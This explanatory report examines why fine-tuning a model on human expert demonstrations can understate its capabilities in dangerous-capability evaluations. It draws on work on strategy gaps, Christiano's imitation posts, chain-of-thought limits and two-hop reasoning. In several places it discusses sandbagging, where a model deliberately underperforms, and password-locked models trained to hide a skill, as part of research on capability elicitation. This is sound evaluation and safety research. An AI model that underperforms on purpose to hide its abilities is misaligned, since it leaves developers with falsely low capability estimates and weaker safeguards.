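# Why training on human demonstrations can understate what an AI model can do

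## How are human demonstrations used to measure what a model can do?

One way developers test large language models for dangerous skills is to train a model on records of human experts doing a task and then check whether it can do the task. To test hacking, for example, evaluators train a model to imitate skilled people breaking into practice systems, then give it new practice systems to break into. If it fails, they conclude that it cannot hack at a human level. They may be wrong, because the model might have succeeded by dividing the work differently or by writing out its reasoning in a way that no human would. The example comes from *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025), a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, which credits the point to the researcher Fabien Roger.

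In this report, an imitation test is an evaluation that trains a model on demonstrations and then measures the model's success at the task. A demonstration is a recorded example of someone doing the task, such as an answer, a worked solution or a log of actions. The worry in the hacking example is a strategy gap, which is the difference between a model's success using its own best approach and its success using the demonstrated one.

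### What a capability evaluation is for

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which may be much more than what it does by default. Developers use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, and what safeguards it needs. They lose time and money if they overestimate the model's capabilities, but if they underestimate them, they may release a dangerous model without enough safeguards.

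Evaluators therefore try to get the model's best performance, a process called capability elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target as the score a model would likely reach if evaluators put in about as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would. That work might be further training, clever prompts or more computing time per question. The target score thus depends on a guess about the bad actor as well as on the model. Some further trick can always raise the score, so there is no natural place to stop, and the paper leaves open how much effort is enough.

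According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise underestimates of a model's capabilities and match what potential misusers could manage. The Code lists fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, as one of these methods.

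The simplest way to elicit a capability is to ask for it, but this often fails. Small features of a prompt can change the quality of the answer. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, collects broader evidence from two evaluation organisations, Apollo Research and METR. Apollo Research observed that models which fail when given neither examples nor tools often succeed under better elicitation. METR found that, on certain tasks in which a model acts over many steps, the elicitation method affected results much more than the model version did.

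### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) informally distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, which excludes any prompt that supplies the capability itself. For example, if the task is to translate single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knew no French could then look the words up.

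Under these definitions, one successful prompt proves that a model has a capability, but failed prompts can't rule it out, however many there are, because a prompt nobody has tried may work.

Fine-tuning avoids the need to search for a prompt, but its results can be hard to interpret. If a model fails before training and succeeds afterwards, the training may have brought out a skill the model already had, or it may have taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that models in these two cases can have identical scores before training, because a model with a latent skill may behave the same as one without it. The difference matters for risk because a latent skill may need only a little data and computing power to surface, which puts it within reach of people with few resources.

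### Supervised fine-tuning on one example

The training step in an imitation test is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce examples token by token. A token is a word or part of a word. For example, one record might pair the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" with a human expert's response, "340 + 68 = 408". The expert split 24 into 20 and 4, multiplied each by 17, and added the results.

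The model reads the prompt and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token in the record and computes a loss, −log *p*. A token the model expected costs almost nothing, and a surprising one costs a lot. The program then moves one position along and repeats the step. At each position the model sees the expert's text so far, never its own. Tokens in the prompt do not count, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains, so the model learns to produce responses and does not learn to predict questions. For a response of *T* tokens the loss is the average

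$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where the condition after the bar includes the prompt.

Now suppose that this model, left to itself, would usually round 17 up to 20 and correct afterwards: "480 − 72 = 408". Its probabilities for the expert's tokens might look like this (the figures are invented, and each number counts as one token):

| Token in the record | Probability from the model | Loss (natural log) |
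|---|---|---|
| 340 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| + | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 68 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| = | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 408 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The average loss is 0.68, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the first token. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the model as moving towards each token "in proportion to how unlikely it was to generate that token itself". The push on the model's raw score for a recorded token is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so the push is 0.95 for "340" and 0.03 for "408". Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever "340" gains must come from other first tokens, and "480" has the most probability to lose.

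Both routes reach 408. The evaluator wanted to know whether the model can multiply, but the training mostly changed how it starts. That does no harm here, because any model that can do one sum can do the other. It would do harm on a task where the model carries out the expert's route badly and its own route well.

The loss is also a poor direct measure of success. The textbook *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press) gives the example of a loss that falls from 2.3 to 1.8. With natural logarithms, the typical probability the model assigns to the recorded token has risen from about 10% to about 17%. The model now imitates the records better. To find out whether it also solves more problems, evaluators test it afterwards on tasks kept out of the training set.

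### What a human record leaves out

The simplest kind of record is a final answer alone, such as the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice test, or "408". It doesn't prescribe a method, but a model trained on such answers learns to respond immediately, without working through the problem, which may guarantee failure on a hard one. Each answer also carries little information, which Greenblatt and colleagues suggest is one reason their multiple-choice task needed many more examples than tasks with long written responses.

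Worked solutions usually leave out some of the work that produced them. People who write up a proof or a program seldom include the attempts they abandoned, the checks they did in their heads or the hunch they started from. They also skip steps their readers would find obvious. A model trained to imitate these solutions learns to skip the same steps, whether or not it can reliably reach the right answer without them.

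Action logs record tasks that an expert carries out on a computer over many steps. A log of an expert fixing a faulty program would contain the expert's commands and edits, along with the machine's replies. Evaluators normally leave the replies out of the loss. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to model training, advises checking before a long run that tool results do not count as targets. The model thus learns which command the expert typed after which reply, but not why, unless someone asked the expert to narrate. Records of the same task can include or omit this reasoning. Redwood Research, for example, describes expert chess data as either moves alone or reasoning followed by moves.

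### Where training examples come from

Researchers use terms from reinforcement learning to describe where training data come from. On-policy data are sampled from the model being trained, such as its own attempts at a set of algebra problems. Off-policy data come from any other source, including human demonstrations such as a mathematician's solutions to the same problems. Thinking Machines compares the two to ways of learning chess. A novice who plays without a coach gets feedback on their own moves, but only as a win or a loss at the end. Watching a grandmaster shows the novice excellent moves, but in positions that novices rarely reach.

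Off-model data are off-policy data that a different model wrote. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic used such data in 2024 when it evaluated Claude 3 after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a 2026 forum post, describes data that were off-policy but not off-model. The experimenters told a model to talk like a pirate, then trained the same model on its own answers without the pirate instruction. The answers were off-policy because the model would not have written them under its normal instructions.

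### Routes that a record may not show

A model can often do more when it can work through a task in steps. In a chain of thought, it writes out reasoning before its answer and builds on what it has written. Once it has written "480" and "72", for example, it only has to subtract to get 408. Decomposition splits a task into subtasks that the model solves one at a time. To find contradictions in a long contract, it might first list every obligation and then compare them in pairs.

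Many evaluations place the model inside an agent scaffold, a program that passes it tools and results and determines what it works on next. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on questions that call for web searches and file reading. In one of them, the same model plans the subtasks, carries them out and reviews progress in three separate roles. On the harder questions, the accuracy of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, differed by 28 percentage points between scaffolds when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the other two, so the way the scaffolds organized the work may not explain the whole gap. Even a 14-point gap is large enough to change a conclusion about what a model can do, and fine-tuning on demonstrations does not by itself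 measure the gains from a better scaffold.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Greenblatt and colleagues used a simple version called expert iteration. The model tries 640 problems, and a checker scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The model then trains on 64 of the best attempts, and the cycle repeats. Since the checker scores only the result, "480 − 72 = 408" gets the same score as the expert's sum.

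Evaluators can also allow more attempts. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI reported pass@12 for GPT-5 on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises in which the solver must find a hidden string.

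### Why evaluators turn to human data

Reinforcement learning (RL) can reward any successful route, but it has nothing to reinforce if every attempt scores 0. On the hardest tasks, which are often the ones of most concern, a model may fail every time. A human demonstration provides a solution even if the model would never have found one. It also shows work at the level the evaluator cares about, so a test for expert skill can train the model on what experts did. Redwood Research adds that human data relies less on the model under test, which is useful when evaluators doubt the model's own output.

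In experiments with password-locked models, which researchers train to show a skill only when a password is in the prompt, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring out the skill. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a study of models that underperform on purpose, calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted way to elicit hidden capabilities.

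The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had published about elicitation by November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts and versions of a model trained without refusals. The Institute found no mention of elicitation from the other five, and its summary lists no company that fine-tuned a model on records of human experts. Companies may run such tests without publishing them, but the arguments for and against imitation tests rely mainly on research experiments. Much of the argument depends on Redwood Research's statement that demonstrations can bring a model only up to the level of the records or the level at which it can imitate them, whichever is lower.

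## What does it prove when a model trained on human demonstrations still fails?

A failed imitation test proves that the model could not do the task the way the demonstrators did it after this particular training. Evaluators usually want to conclude that the model cannot do the task at all, which requires an assumption that the test does not check.

Redwood Research's post, by Julian Stastny and Buck Shlegeris, contains both the inference and the reason to doubt it. LessWrong's *Sandbagging (AI)* page dates the post to 8 May 2025. Most of it concerns models that might underperform on purpose, but the problem with human demonstrations would arise even in a model that never did so.

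### The minimum bound and the missing premise

Redwood's minimum bound guarantees performance up to the skill in the data or the model's ability to imitate it, whichever is lower. The guarantee holds only if the evaluator has enough demonstrations, the model has the capacity to fit them, and the test problems are roughly the same kind as the training problems.

The post applies this bound to chess. A developer trains a model on grandmasters' games, and the model still plays worse than a grandmaster. Redwood infers that the model's true ability before training was "probably" below grandmaster level too.

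If a model trained on grandmaster-level games plays below that level, it must have failed to imitate them well enough. This doesn't by itself show that the model can't play at grandmaster level. To conclude that, an evaluator must also assume that a model able to reach grandmaster level by any method could reach it by the grandmasters' method.

The assumption is fairly safe for chess moves, because the record contains little except the moves, and a strong move is the same whoever finds it. It is safer still for simple labelling. Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. A label such as "cat" records no method, so a system that can recognise cats in its own way loses nothing by copying it.

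The assumption is weaker when a demonstration mostly records how the expert worked. In Redwood's hacking example, an expert's log is a sequence of decisions, and a model has to reproduce the whole sequence to benefit from it, even if it would do better by dividing the work differently or reasoning in another way.

### How large the error can be

Let *m*(*s*) be the share of test tasks that the model completes when it follows approach *s* as well as it can. The model's capability is its success by whichever approach suits it best:

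$$C = \max_s m(s).$$

The demonstrations show one approach, *h*, the human one. The score on the imitation test is

$$T = m(h) - \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the training shortfall, meaning the success that the model loses because it saw too few examples, trained for too short a time or did not carry the lessons over to new problems. Subtracting one line from the other gives the amount by which the test understates the model:

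$$C - T = \underbrace{\max_s m(s) - m(h)}_{\text{strategy gap}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{training shortfall}}.$$

The strategy gap cannot be negative, because the maximum is taken over a set of approaches that includes the human one. Better training of the same kind shrinks ε but does not change the strategy gap, unless the training runs long enough to teach the model steps it could not do before. In that case *m*(*h*) itself rises, but the test then measures a skill the model learned from the training.

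Suppose an expert does a task in ten large steps, and the model can do the same task in thirty small ones. If one step fails, the whole attempt fails, and the steps fail independently. The chance of finishing is then the chance of completing one step, raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Who, and by what approach | Steps | Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
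| Expert, own approach | 10 large | 0.99 | 90% |
| Model, expert's approach, ideal training | 10 large | 0.70 | 3% |
| Model, expert's approach, actual training | 10 large | 0.68 | 2% |
| Model, own approach | 30 small | 0.98 | 55% |

The model scores 2% on the test but can succeed 55% of the time. Before rounding, the test understates its ability by 52.4 percentage points, with 51.7 due to the strategy gap and 0.7 to the training shortfall. An evaluator who suspected poor training could remove the shortfall by collecting far more demonstrations, but the score would rise only from 2% to 3%. It would then stop rising, which would make it look very much as if the model had reached the limit of its ability.

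Small steps help only if the model is reliable enough at each one. Here, three small steps replace each large step, which succeeds 70% of the time, so each small step must succeed more than about 89% of the time (the cube root of 0.70) for the model to do better. If each succeeds 98% of the time, all three succeed 94% of the time.

The minimum bound holds in this example. The demonstrations show 90% skill, the model can reach only 3% by imitating them, and ideal training therefore yields 3%. It is also true that the model is below expert level. But if a developer's safeguards should start once a model succeeds one time in ten, the test would give that developer the wrong answer by a wide margin.

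### Which approaches count

The maximum in the formula needs a limit on what counts as an approach, since a scaffold containing the answers would give any model a score of 100%. Greenblatt and colleagues require that a prompt not supply the capability itself, and the same rule works for approaches.

The set of available approaches also depends on who is using the model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition of possessing a capability covers what someone could exploit through a prompting interface, but not what people with the model's weights could easily bring out by training it further. Those people have more approaches available, so they can get the same model to do more.

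*Stress-testing capability elicitation by training password-locked models* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2024), a post that accompanied the paper on the password-locked experiments, says that developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights need to estimate what the model could do with the best scaffold anyone will be able to build over the next several years, because nobody can take published weights back. On that standard, *C* also includes approaches that do not exist yet. Evaluators can measure *m*(*s*) only for the approaches they try, so the highest score they find is a lower bound on the maximum.

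### Christiano's walker and crawler

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described the underlying problem by the mid-2010s, before anyone was running imitation tests on language models. He was interested in imitation as a way to build safe systems, because a system that only does what its user would do in its place should not carry out a plan that would horrify the user. But humans and machines are good at different things, and a machine that cannot copy a person's way of doing a job may learn nothing useful from watching them do it.

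Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a training setup with a human named Hugh, an AI system named Arthur that has to learn a task, and a second AI system named Eva that judges. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task, and Eva guesses who produced each output. Hugh must always complete the task, but he tries to make his work look like Arthur's. Training rewards Arthur only for passing as Hugh. Nobody tells Arthur what the task is or scores him on it.

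They repeat the game until one of them can't do their part: Eva can no longer tell Arthur and Hugh apart, Hugh cannot complete the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur cannot look like Hugh. In the first case, Arthur is completing the task.

Christiano says that this procedure can teach Arthur whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do, but he warns that the intersection may be much weaker than either of them. Suppose Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling. Both can cross a room, but the intersection cannot move at all because they share no way of moving.

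The formal definition is about dividing up the ways of achieving a task *X*. Eva looks for a partition of those ways into two sets, *H* and *A*, such that

- Hugh cannot learn to achieve *X* by any means in *A*, and
- Arthur cannot learn to achieve *X* by any means in *H*.

The intersection can achieve *X* if and only if Eva cannot learn such a partition. In the example, she puts walking in *H* and crawling in *A*, which satisfies both conditions. The definition depends on Eva, because a weaker judge might not notice the difference between walking and crawling and would then find no partition.

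Christiano then asks what one can infer when the training fails. Arthur is not achieving *X*, while Hugh always does, and by assumption Eva can tell success from failure. So Eva can tell Arthur from Hugh, and the way she does so divides the successful methods into those only Hugh can use and those, if any, only Arthur can use. Christiano finds it intuitive to conclude that Arthur cannot accomplish the task in a human-like way. A failed imitation test can't establish more than that about a model. It doesn't show that the model can't do the task another way, just as the crawler fails every walking test but can still cross the room.

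### Demonstrations that the learner can copy

The most original part of the proposed game is that Hugh changes how he works until the learner can follow him. In an ordinary imitation test, the experts record their demonstrations in advance and never find out which parts the model could not copy.

This splits the strategy gap into two parts. Let *S* be the set of approaches that a human is able to carry out. Then

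$$m(h) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S} m(s) \;\le\; C.$$

An evaluator could recover the distance between the left and the middle by asking humans for different demonstrations, but the distance between the middle and the right is out of reach for any unaided human. In the invented example, an expert could work through the thirty small steps, however tedious, so better demonstrations could recover the whole gap. Hugh cannot crawl, so the crawler's whole gap lies between the middle and the right.

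A companion post, Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, shows how the adjustment might work in a video game. Christiano compares his scheme with a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng. In that method, a program repeatedly looks for features that separate the expert's play from the learner's, then trains the learner to match the expert on them. Suppose the human sometimes collects a star, but the learner cannot. The program may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. The learner then spends its training trying to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing differently. Christiano proposes that the human look at the rule, stop collecting stars while still scoring as well as possible, and do the same with each rule the program finds next.

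He expects this to be harder in general. A human player may be unable to move through the game the way an AI player does. One fix is to have the human direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", so that the human makes the large decisions and the AI handles the fine movements.

The two posts rely on examples and contain no experiments. The scheme also requires Eva to recognise success, which is often hard to check, and Hugh to understand Eva's judgments well enough to adapt to them. Christiano calls the procedure quite labour-intensive. He also suspects that researchers who train systems by imitation already do something like it informally, by choosing tasks that current systems can accomplish and methods that they can copy. Evaluators skip that adjustment when they hire experts and ask them to work as they normally would.

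### When copying is harder than doing

Christiano also gives an example in which imitation leads the learner to do worse than it could alone. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds each time, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it takes about ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

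By many natural definitions, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. The loss from supervised fine-tuning shows why. Write *f* for the probability that the robot gives to a fast success, *x* for a collapse and *w* for a slow success. Averaged over the person's trials, the loss is

$$L = -0.95\log f - 0.05\log x.$$

The formula has no term for slow success, because the person never did it, so any probability the robot puts there is wasted. The robot cannot raise *f* much above zero, so the remaining probability goes to *x*, and the robot learns to knock the pile over.

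The example also shows that "ability to imitate" in Redwood's bound must mean how often the learner succeeds when it follows the demonstrated approach. If it meant how closely the learner can copy the record, this robot would do well, since it copies the failures almost perfectly. Under the success-rate definition, the bound still holds, but it guarantees nothing for this robot, which almost never succeeds with the demonstrated approach.

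Real imitation tests are less extreme. Evaluators can discard the failed recordings, which removes the reward for knocking the pile over, though it still gives no credit for stacking slowly. A language model also generates its output token by token and does not choose between whole outcomes at the start, so it may begin the expert's route and go wrong partway through. The final score does not distinguish this failure from never starting the expert's route.

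In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader claim in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which objects to a later plan of Christiano's that relied on imitating humans. He wrote that "in general exact imitation is a bigger ask than superior capability." Building a Go program that beats the master Shuusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar cannot tell from his. Likewise, a human is far smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Christiano's reply in the same document begins "Totally agree".

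Training by imitation could also understate what a person can do. If a person were trained on a calculator's records, in which "17 × 24" is followed at once by "408", and then tested on long multiplications without paper, they would fail most of them. A tester who concluded that people cannot multiply would be making the mistake that Redwood warns about.

Yudkowsky's claim applies only partly here, because he was writing about imitation so exact that nobody could detect it. The loss in an imitation test does penalise every departure from the record, but the score depends only on whether the model completes the task, which a clumsy imitation of an expert can still do. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* fits better, because Christiano makes the milder claim there that learning to imitate is often more challenging than achieving the goal by other means. How often is an empirical question,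 and none of these posts measures it. Researchers did regard imitation as an unsolved problem at the time. The AI safety research agenda by Taylor and co-authors (2016) included, among its eight topics, how to get systems to imitate humans engaged in complex and difficult tasks.

### What makes a demonstration good enough

Work on password-locked models brought the idea into capability evaluation. The post *Password-locked models* claimed that after an evaluator fine-tunes such a model on high-quality demonstrations, it cannot look much less capable than it is. The claim is not limited to models that can follow the demonstrations.

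By June 2024, Roger and Greenblatt had written that a huge number of high-quality demonstrations would force a model to do a task well if they also closely matched how the AI would best do it. They added that such demonstrations may be very hard to create. An evaluator may be unable to afford enough of them, or nobody may be able to write them in a reasonable time, either because the task takes superhuman ability or because the right demonstration would involve "AI specific reasoning structures that humans don't understand". In the formula, demonstrations of this last kind lie outside the set *S*, and Hugh could not produce them however willing he was to adapt. The 2025 post, which credits Roger, explains what this means for interpreting a failed test.

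In the accompanying paper, Greenblatt and colleagues show the effect in a model whose capability they knew. They asked GPT-4 to introduce a mistake into working programs and to explain what was wrong. A password-locked model then had to explain the mistakes itself, and an answer counted as correct if it was close enough in meaning to GPT-4's explanation. The researchers could check how well the model could do this by supplying the password. When they fine-tuned it on GPT-4's explanations without the password, it never reached that level, no matter how many explanations they used. It came very close when they trained it instead on answers from the model whose skill was locked behind the password.

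The researchers think the model probably could not fit GPT-4's explanations well. They also point out that the model learned the hidden skill through reinforcement learning, which had produced better critiques than imitating the explanations did. So fine-tuning on good demonstrations still gave too low a score for a skill the model had.

The experiment tests human data only indirectly, because GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. The locked model had also already trained on answers like the demonstrations that worked, so those were bound to be easy for it to copy. Of the four main tasks, only the critiques showed the gap. On coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, high-quality demonstrations brought the model close to its full performance. The extra premise was therefore roughly true for most of the tasks, but an evaluator who saw only the low score on the critiques could not have known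 that it was false there.

### What a pass shows

If the trained model plays chess like a grandmaster, the evaluator knows that someone can get it to play at that level, without assuming anything about methods, because the model has done the task. The result does not show whether the model had the skill before the training, but that may not matter to a developer who wants to know what a bad actor could achieve with the same data and computing power.

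Passing the test reveals little about how much more the model can do. Redwood notes that a model which matches a grandmaster after fine-tuning may have had superhuman chess ability beforehand. The training rewards the grandmaster's move in every position, so when the model would have found a better move, the training pushes it towards the worse one. The test is therefore designed to bring out only the level of ability shown in the demonstrations, and a model that can just reach that level gets about the same score as one that could have gone far beyond it.

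Passes and failures both give a lower bound on the model's capability, and the bound from a failure is low. How much a failure should change an evaluator's mind depends on how likely the model is to have a better approach than the human one.

### Can imitation exceed the demonstrator?

If trained models regularly outperformed the people they imitated, the demonstrators' skill would limit them less, and a failure might be stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability. But Christiano writes that Abbeel and Ng's method can never outperform the expert, and that it reproduces every quirk of the expert's play that its features can measure. He thinks imitation can still exceed human level if the demonstrators use AI systems to help them, since the learner then copies the human and the AI together. This help makes the demonstrations more skilled, but it doesn't make them easier to copy.

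A learner can also do better than its demonstrators by avoiding their mistakes. Suppose experts find the best move in some position 60% of the time and make one of several errors the other 40%. A model that has learned these proportions and always plays the most likely move will play the best move every time.

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B, though less accurate than they were with the password. The researchers attribute this to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's work outperforms it. In such cases the trained model draws on more than the demonstrated approach, so its score can exceed *m*(*h*), which makes the training shortfall in the formula negative.

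Redwood mentions weak-to-strong generalisation in a footnote as something evaluators might hope for, but considers it dangerous to rely on if a model may be underperforming on purpose. There are other reasons for caution. Roger and Greenblatt found that training too long on weak examples raised performance, but they describe this as a spurious phenomenon. The Llama 7B answers were also poor because they contained errors, and a stronger model can do better by not repeating them. GPT-4's explanations of faulty code, by contrast, were good, but the model could not follow them well. Human experts' records are likely to resemble GPT-4's explanations more than Llama 7B's answers, since the experts are skilled and work in ways that suit themselves.

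## Why would a model's best way of doing a task differ from a human's?

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, while a person keeping track of something complicated can think for as long as they like before writing anything down. An expert's approach can therefore work poorly for a model, even if the expert explained it well and the model has plenty of examples.

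### A fixed amount of computation per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. To choose the next token, a transformer sends the text so far through every layer once, in what is called a forward pass. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process in parallel, but it adds no layers. When each step of a calculation depends on the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in one pass. To do more, it must write down an intermediate result and start a new pass from it.

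*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that without a chain of thought, a transformer's depth limits how many steps it can do one after another. Writing *k* tokens raises that limit to about *k*, because each written token goes back in as input, so the first layer can use a result that had reached the top layer.

One test task resembles a street performer's cup game. Five cups stand in a row, a list of instructions rearranges them many times, and the player has to work out the final order. Small transformers that answered immediately mostly scored about 20%, no better than picking a number from one to five at random. Transformers that wrote out the order after each instruction did well.

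The written steps helped by doing more than giving the models extra information to learn from. The researchers trained other transformers with the intermediate orders as extra targets, but didn't let them write the orders down and read them back. On the tasks that have to be done in sequence, these models did worse than the ones that could write.

How much writing is enough? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, answer in terms of the input length *n*:

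| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a network of one-way roads connects two towns |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, such as following the cups |
| A power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

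A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic number of steps is about ten. An expert's notes on a long procedure may list only about that many steps, and by this analysis they would help a model very little.

The limits in the table depend on standard but unproven conjectures in complexity theory, and the results on what transformers can do assume a slightly idealised design. They have held up so far, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. But these results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so an evaluator can't use them to determine how many silent steps a particular model can manage on a particular task.

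### Measurements without written reasoning

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many steps small transformers could track. The models had to follow an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations. Without writing anything, a two-layer transformer could track about 8 rotations, a four-layer one about 30, and an eight-layer one about 110. When four-layer models wrote down the orientation after every rotation, they solved lists of up to 128 rotations with perfect accuracy. Replacing the written orientations with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

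They also trained models on reasoning that recorded the orientation only after every second rotation or less often. None of these models did better than chance. A model faces a similar problem when it imitates an expert who leaves out steps that seem obvious. Depth can't be the only reason for the failure, since a four-layer model could track about 30 rotations in one pass when its training supplied the right orientation at every position. Training on the sparser records probably failed to find a method that the network was capable of carrying out. A model may therefore fail at a step the expert skipped because the step doesn't fit in one pass, or because it fits but is very hard to learn from examples that leave it out.

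Larger models depend on written reasoning too. He et al. let four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reason about mathematics problems, then replaced the reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still answered 13% to 33% of these problems correctly, and the largest, Qwen3-32B, did best. On the harder AIME 2024 contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

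These drops may overstate the value of written reasoning. The models had learned to answer after reasoning, and a model trained to answer immediately might do better. They are also small by current standards, and larger models may manage more in a single pass. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model with no written steps still got about 20% of a set of simple maths problems right in languages including French and Chinese. On the harder AIME problems, the study found hardly any sign of silent reasoning. Harder tasks seem to need more written reasoning, and these are the tasks evaluators care about most.

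### Two facts that a model cannot silently combine

Even a short step that involves no math can cause a model trouble. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught several models made-up facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked them which city Russ's spouse was born in. Any person who knew both facts could answer without writing anything down.

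The experiment was much like an imitation test. The researchers made 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data included the combined question with both an immediate answer and a step-by-step one. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts, and the researchers saved the combined questions for the test. The models did well on those questions when they could first write that Russ's spouse was Hay. When they had to name the city immediately, they scored no better than chance, even though they had trained on hundreds of immediate answers. If an evaluator's experts had written only the city in their demonstrations, the evaluator would have concluded that these models can't combine two facts.

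Two steps should fit easily into 32 layers, so the number of steps can't be the problem, but the order of the layers might be. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in a lower layer than Russ's marriage, by the time the pass has found Hay, it has already gone past the layer with the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the layers above them. The models still failed, so the wrong order can't be the whole explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research in which models retrieved the linking person correctly, but the higher layers often didn't use the result.

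The same models could combine two facts silently when both had appeared in the same training document or prompt, and often when they had learned one of the facts during their original training. For example, a model that had just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues warn that a model may fail only because the experiment is artificial, or succeed only because it memorised the answer or used a reasoning shortcut. This makes it hard to predict which of an expert's silent steps a model can follow.

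### Information that the record leaves out

In the examples of the cups and Russ's spouse, the model had all the information it needed but failed to process it. Sometimes the expert acts on information that the model doesn't have. Someone repairing a server may go straight to one configuration file because they remember the same fault from last month, but the log records only the command. A model that imitates many such logs learns that experts open one of several files early on, but not how they choose which one. Longer reasoning can't recover the reason if nothing in the model's input points to it.

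Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents call a version of this problem the imitation gap. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for the difference between a teacher's behaviour and that of a student that imitates the teacher but sees less. One of its examples is a game with four doors. Door 1 has a code lock, and opening it earns 1 point. The student doesn't know the code but could discover it by trial and error. Of the three unlocked doors, one, chosen afresh each round, earns 2 points, and the other two lose 2 points each. The teacher knows which door earns 2 points and always opens it.

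The student sees a teacher who opens doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often for no visible reason, so it learns to pick among them at random. Its average score is ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × (−2), or about −0.67.

| Who, and by what approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| Teacher, opening the good door | 2 |
| Student, working out the code for door 1 | 1 |
| Student, imitating the teacher | −0.67 |

The teacher has no reason to touch door 1, so it never shows the approach that would work much better for the student. The student's best approach scores 1.67 points more than imitating the teacher, and this difference is the strategy gap. Weihs and colleagues' imitation gap instead compares the student with the teacher, whose score the student can't reach by any approach.

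They prove a general rule for such cases. Let *s* be the full situation, *o* the part that the student can see, and π the probabilities of each action. A student that imitates as well as possible ends up with

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \mid \text{the student sees } o\right].$$

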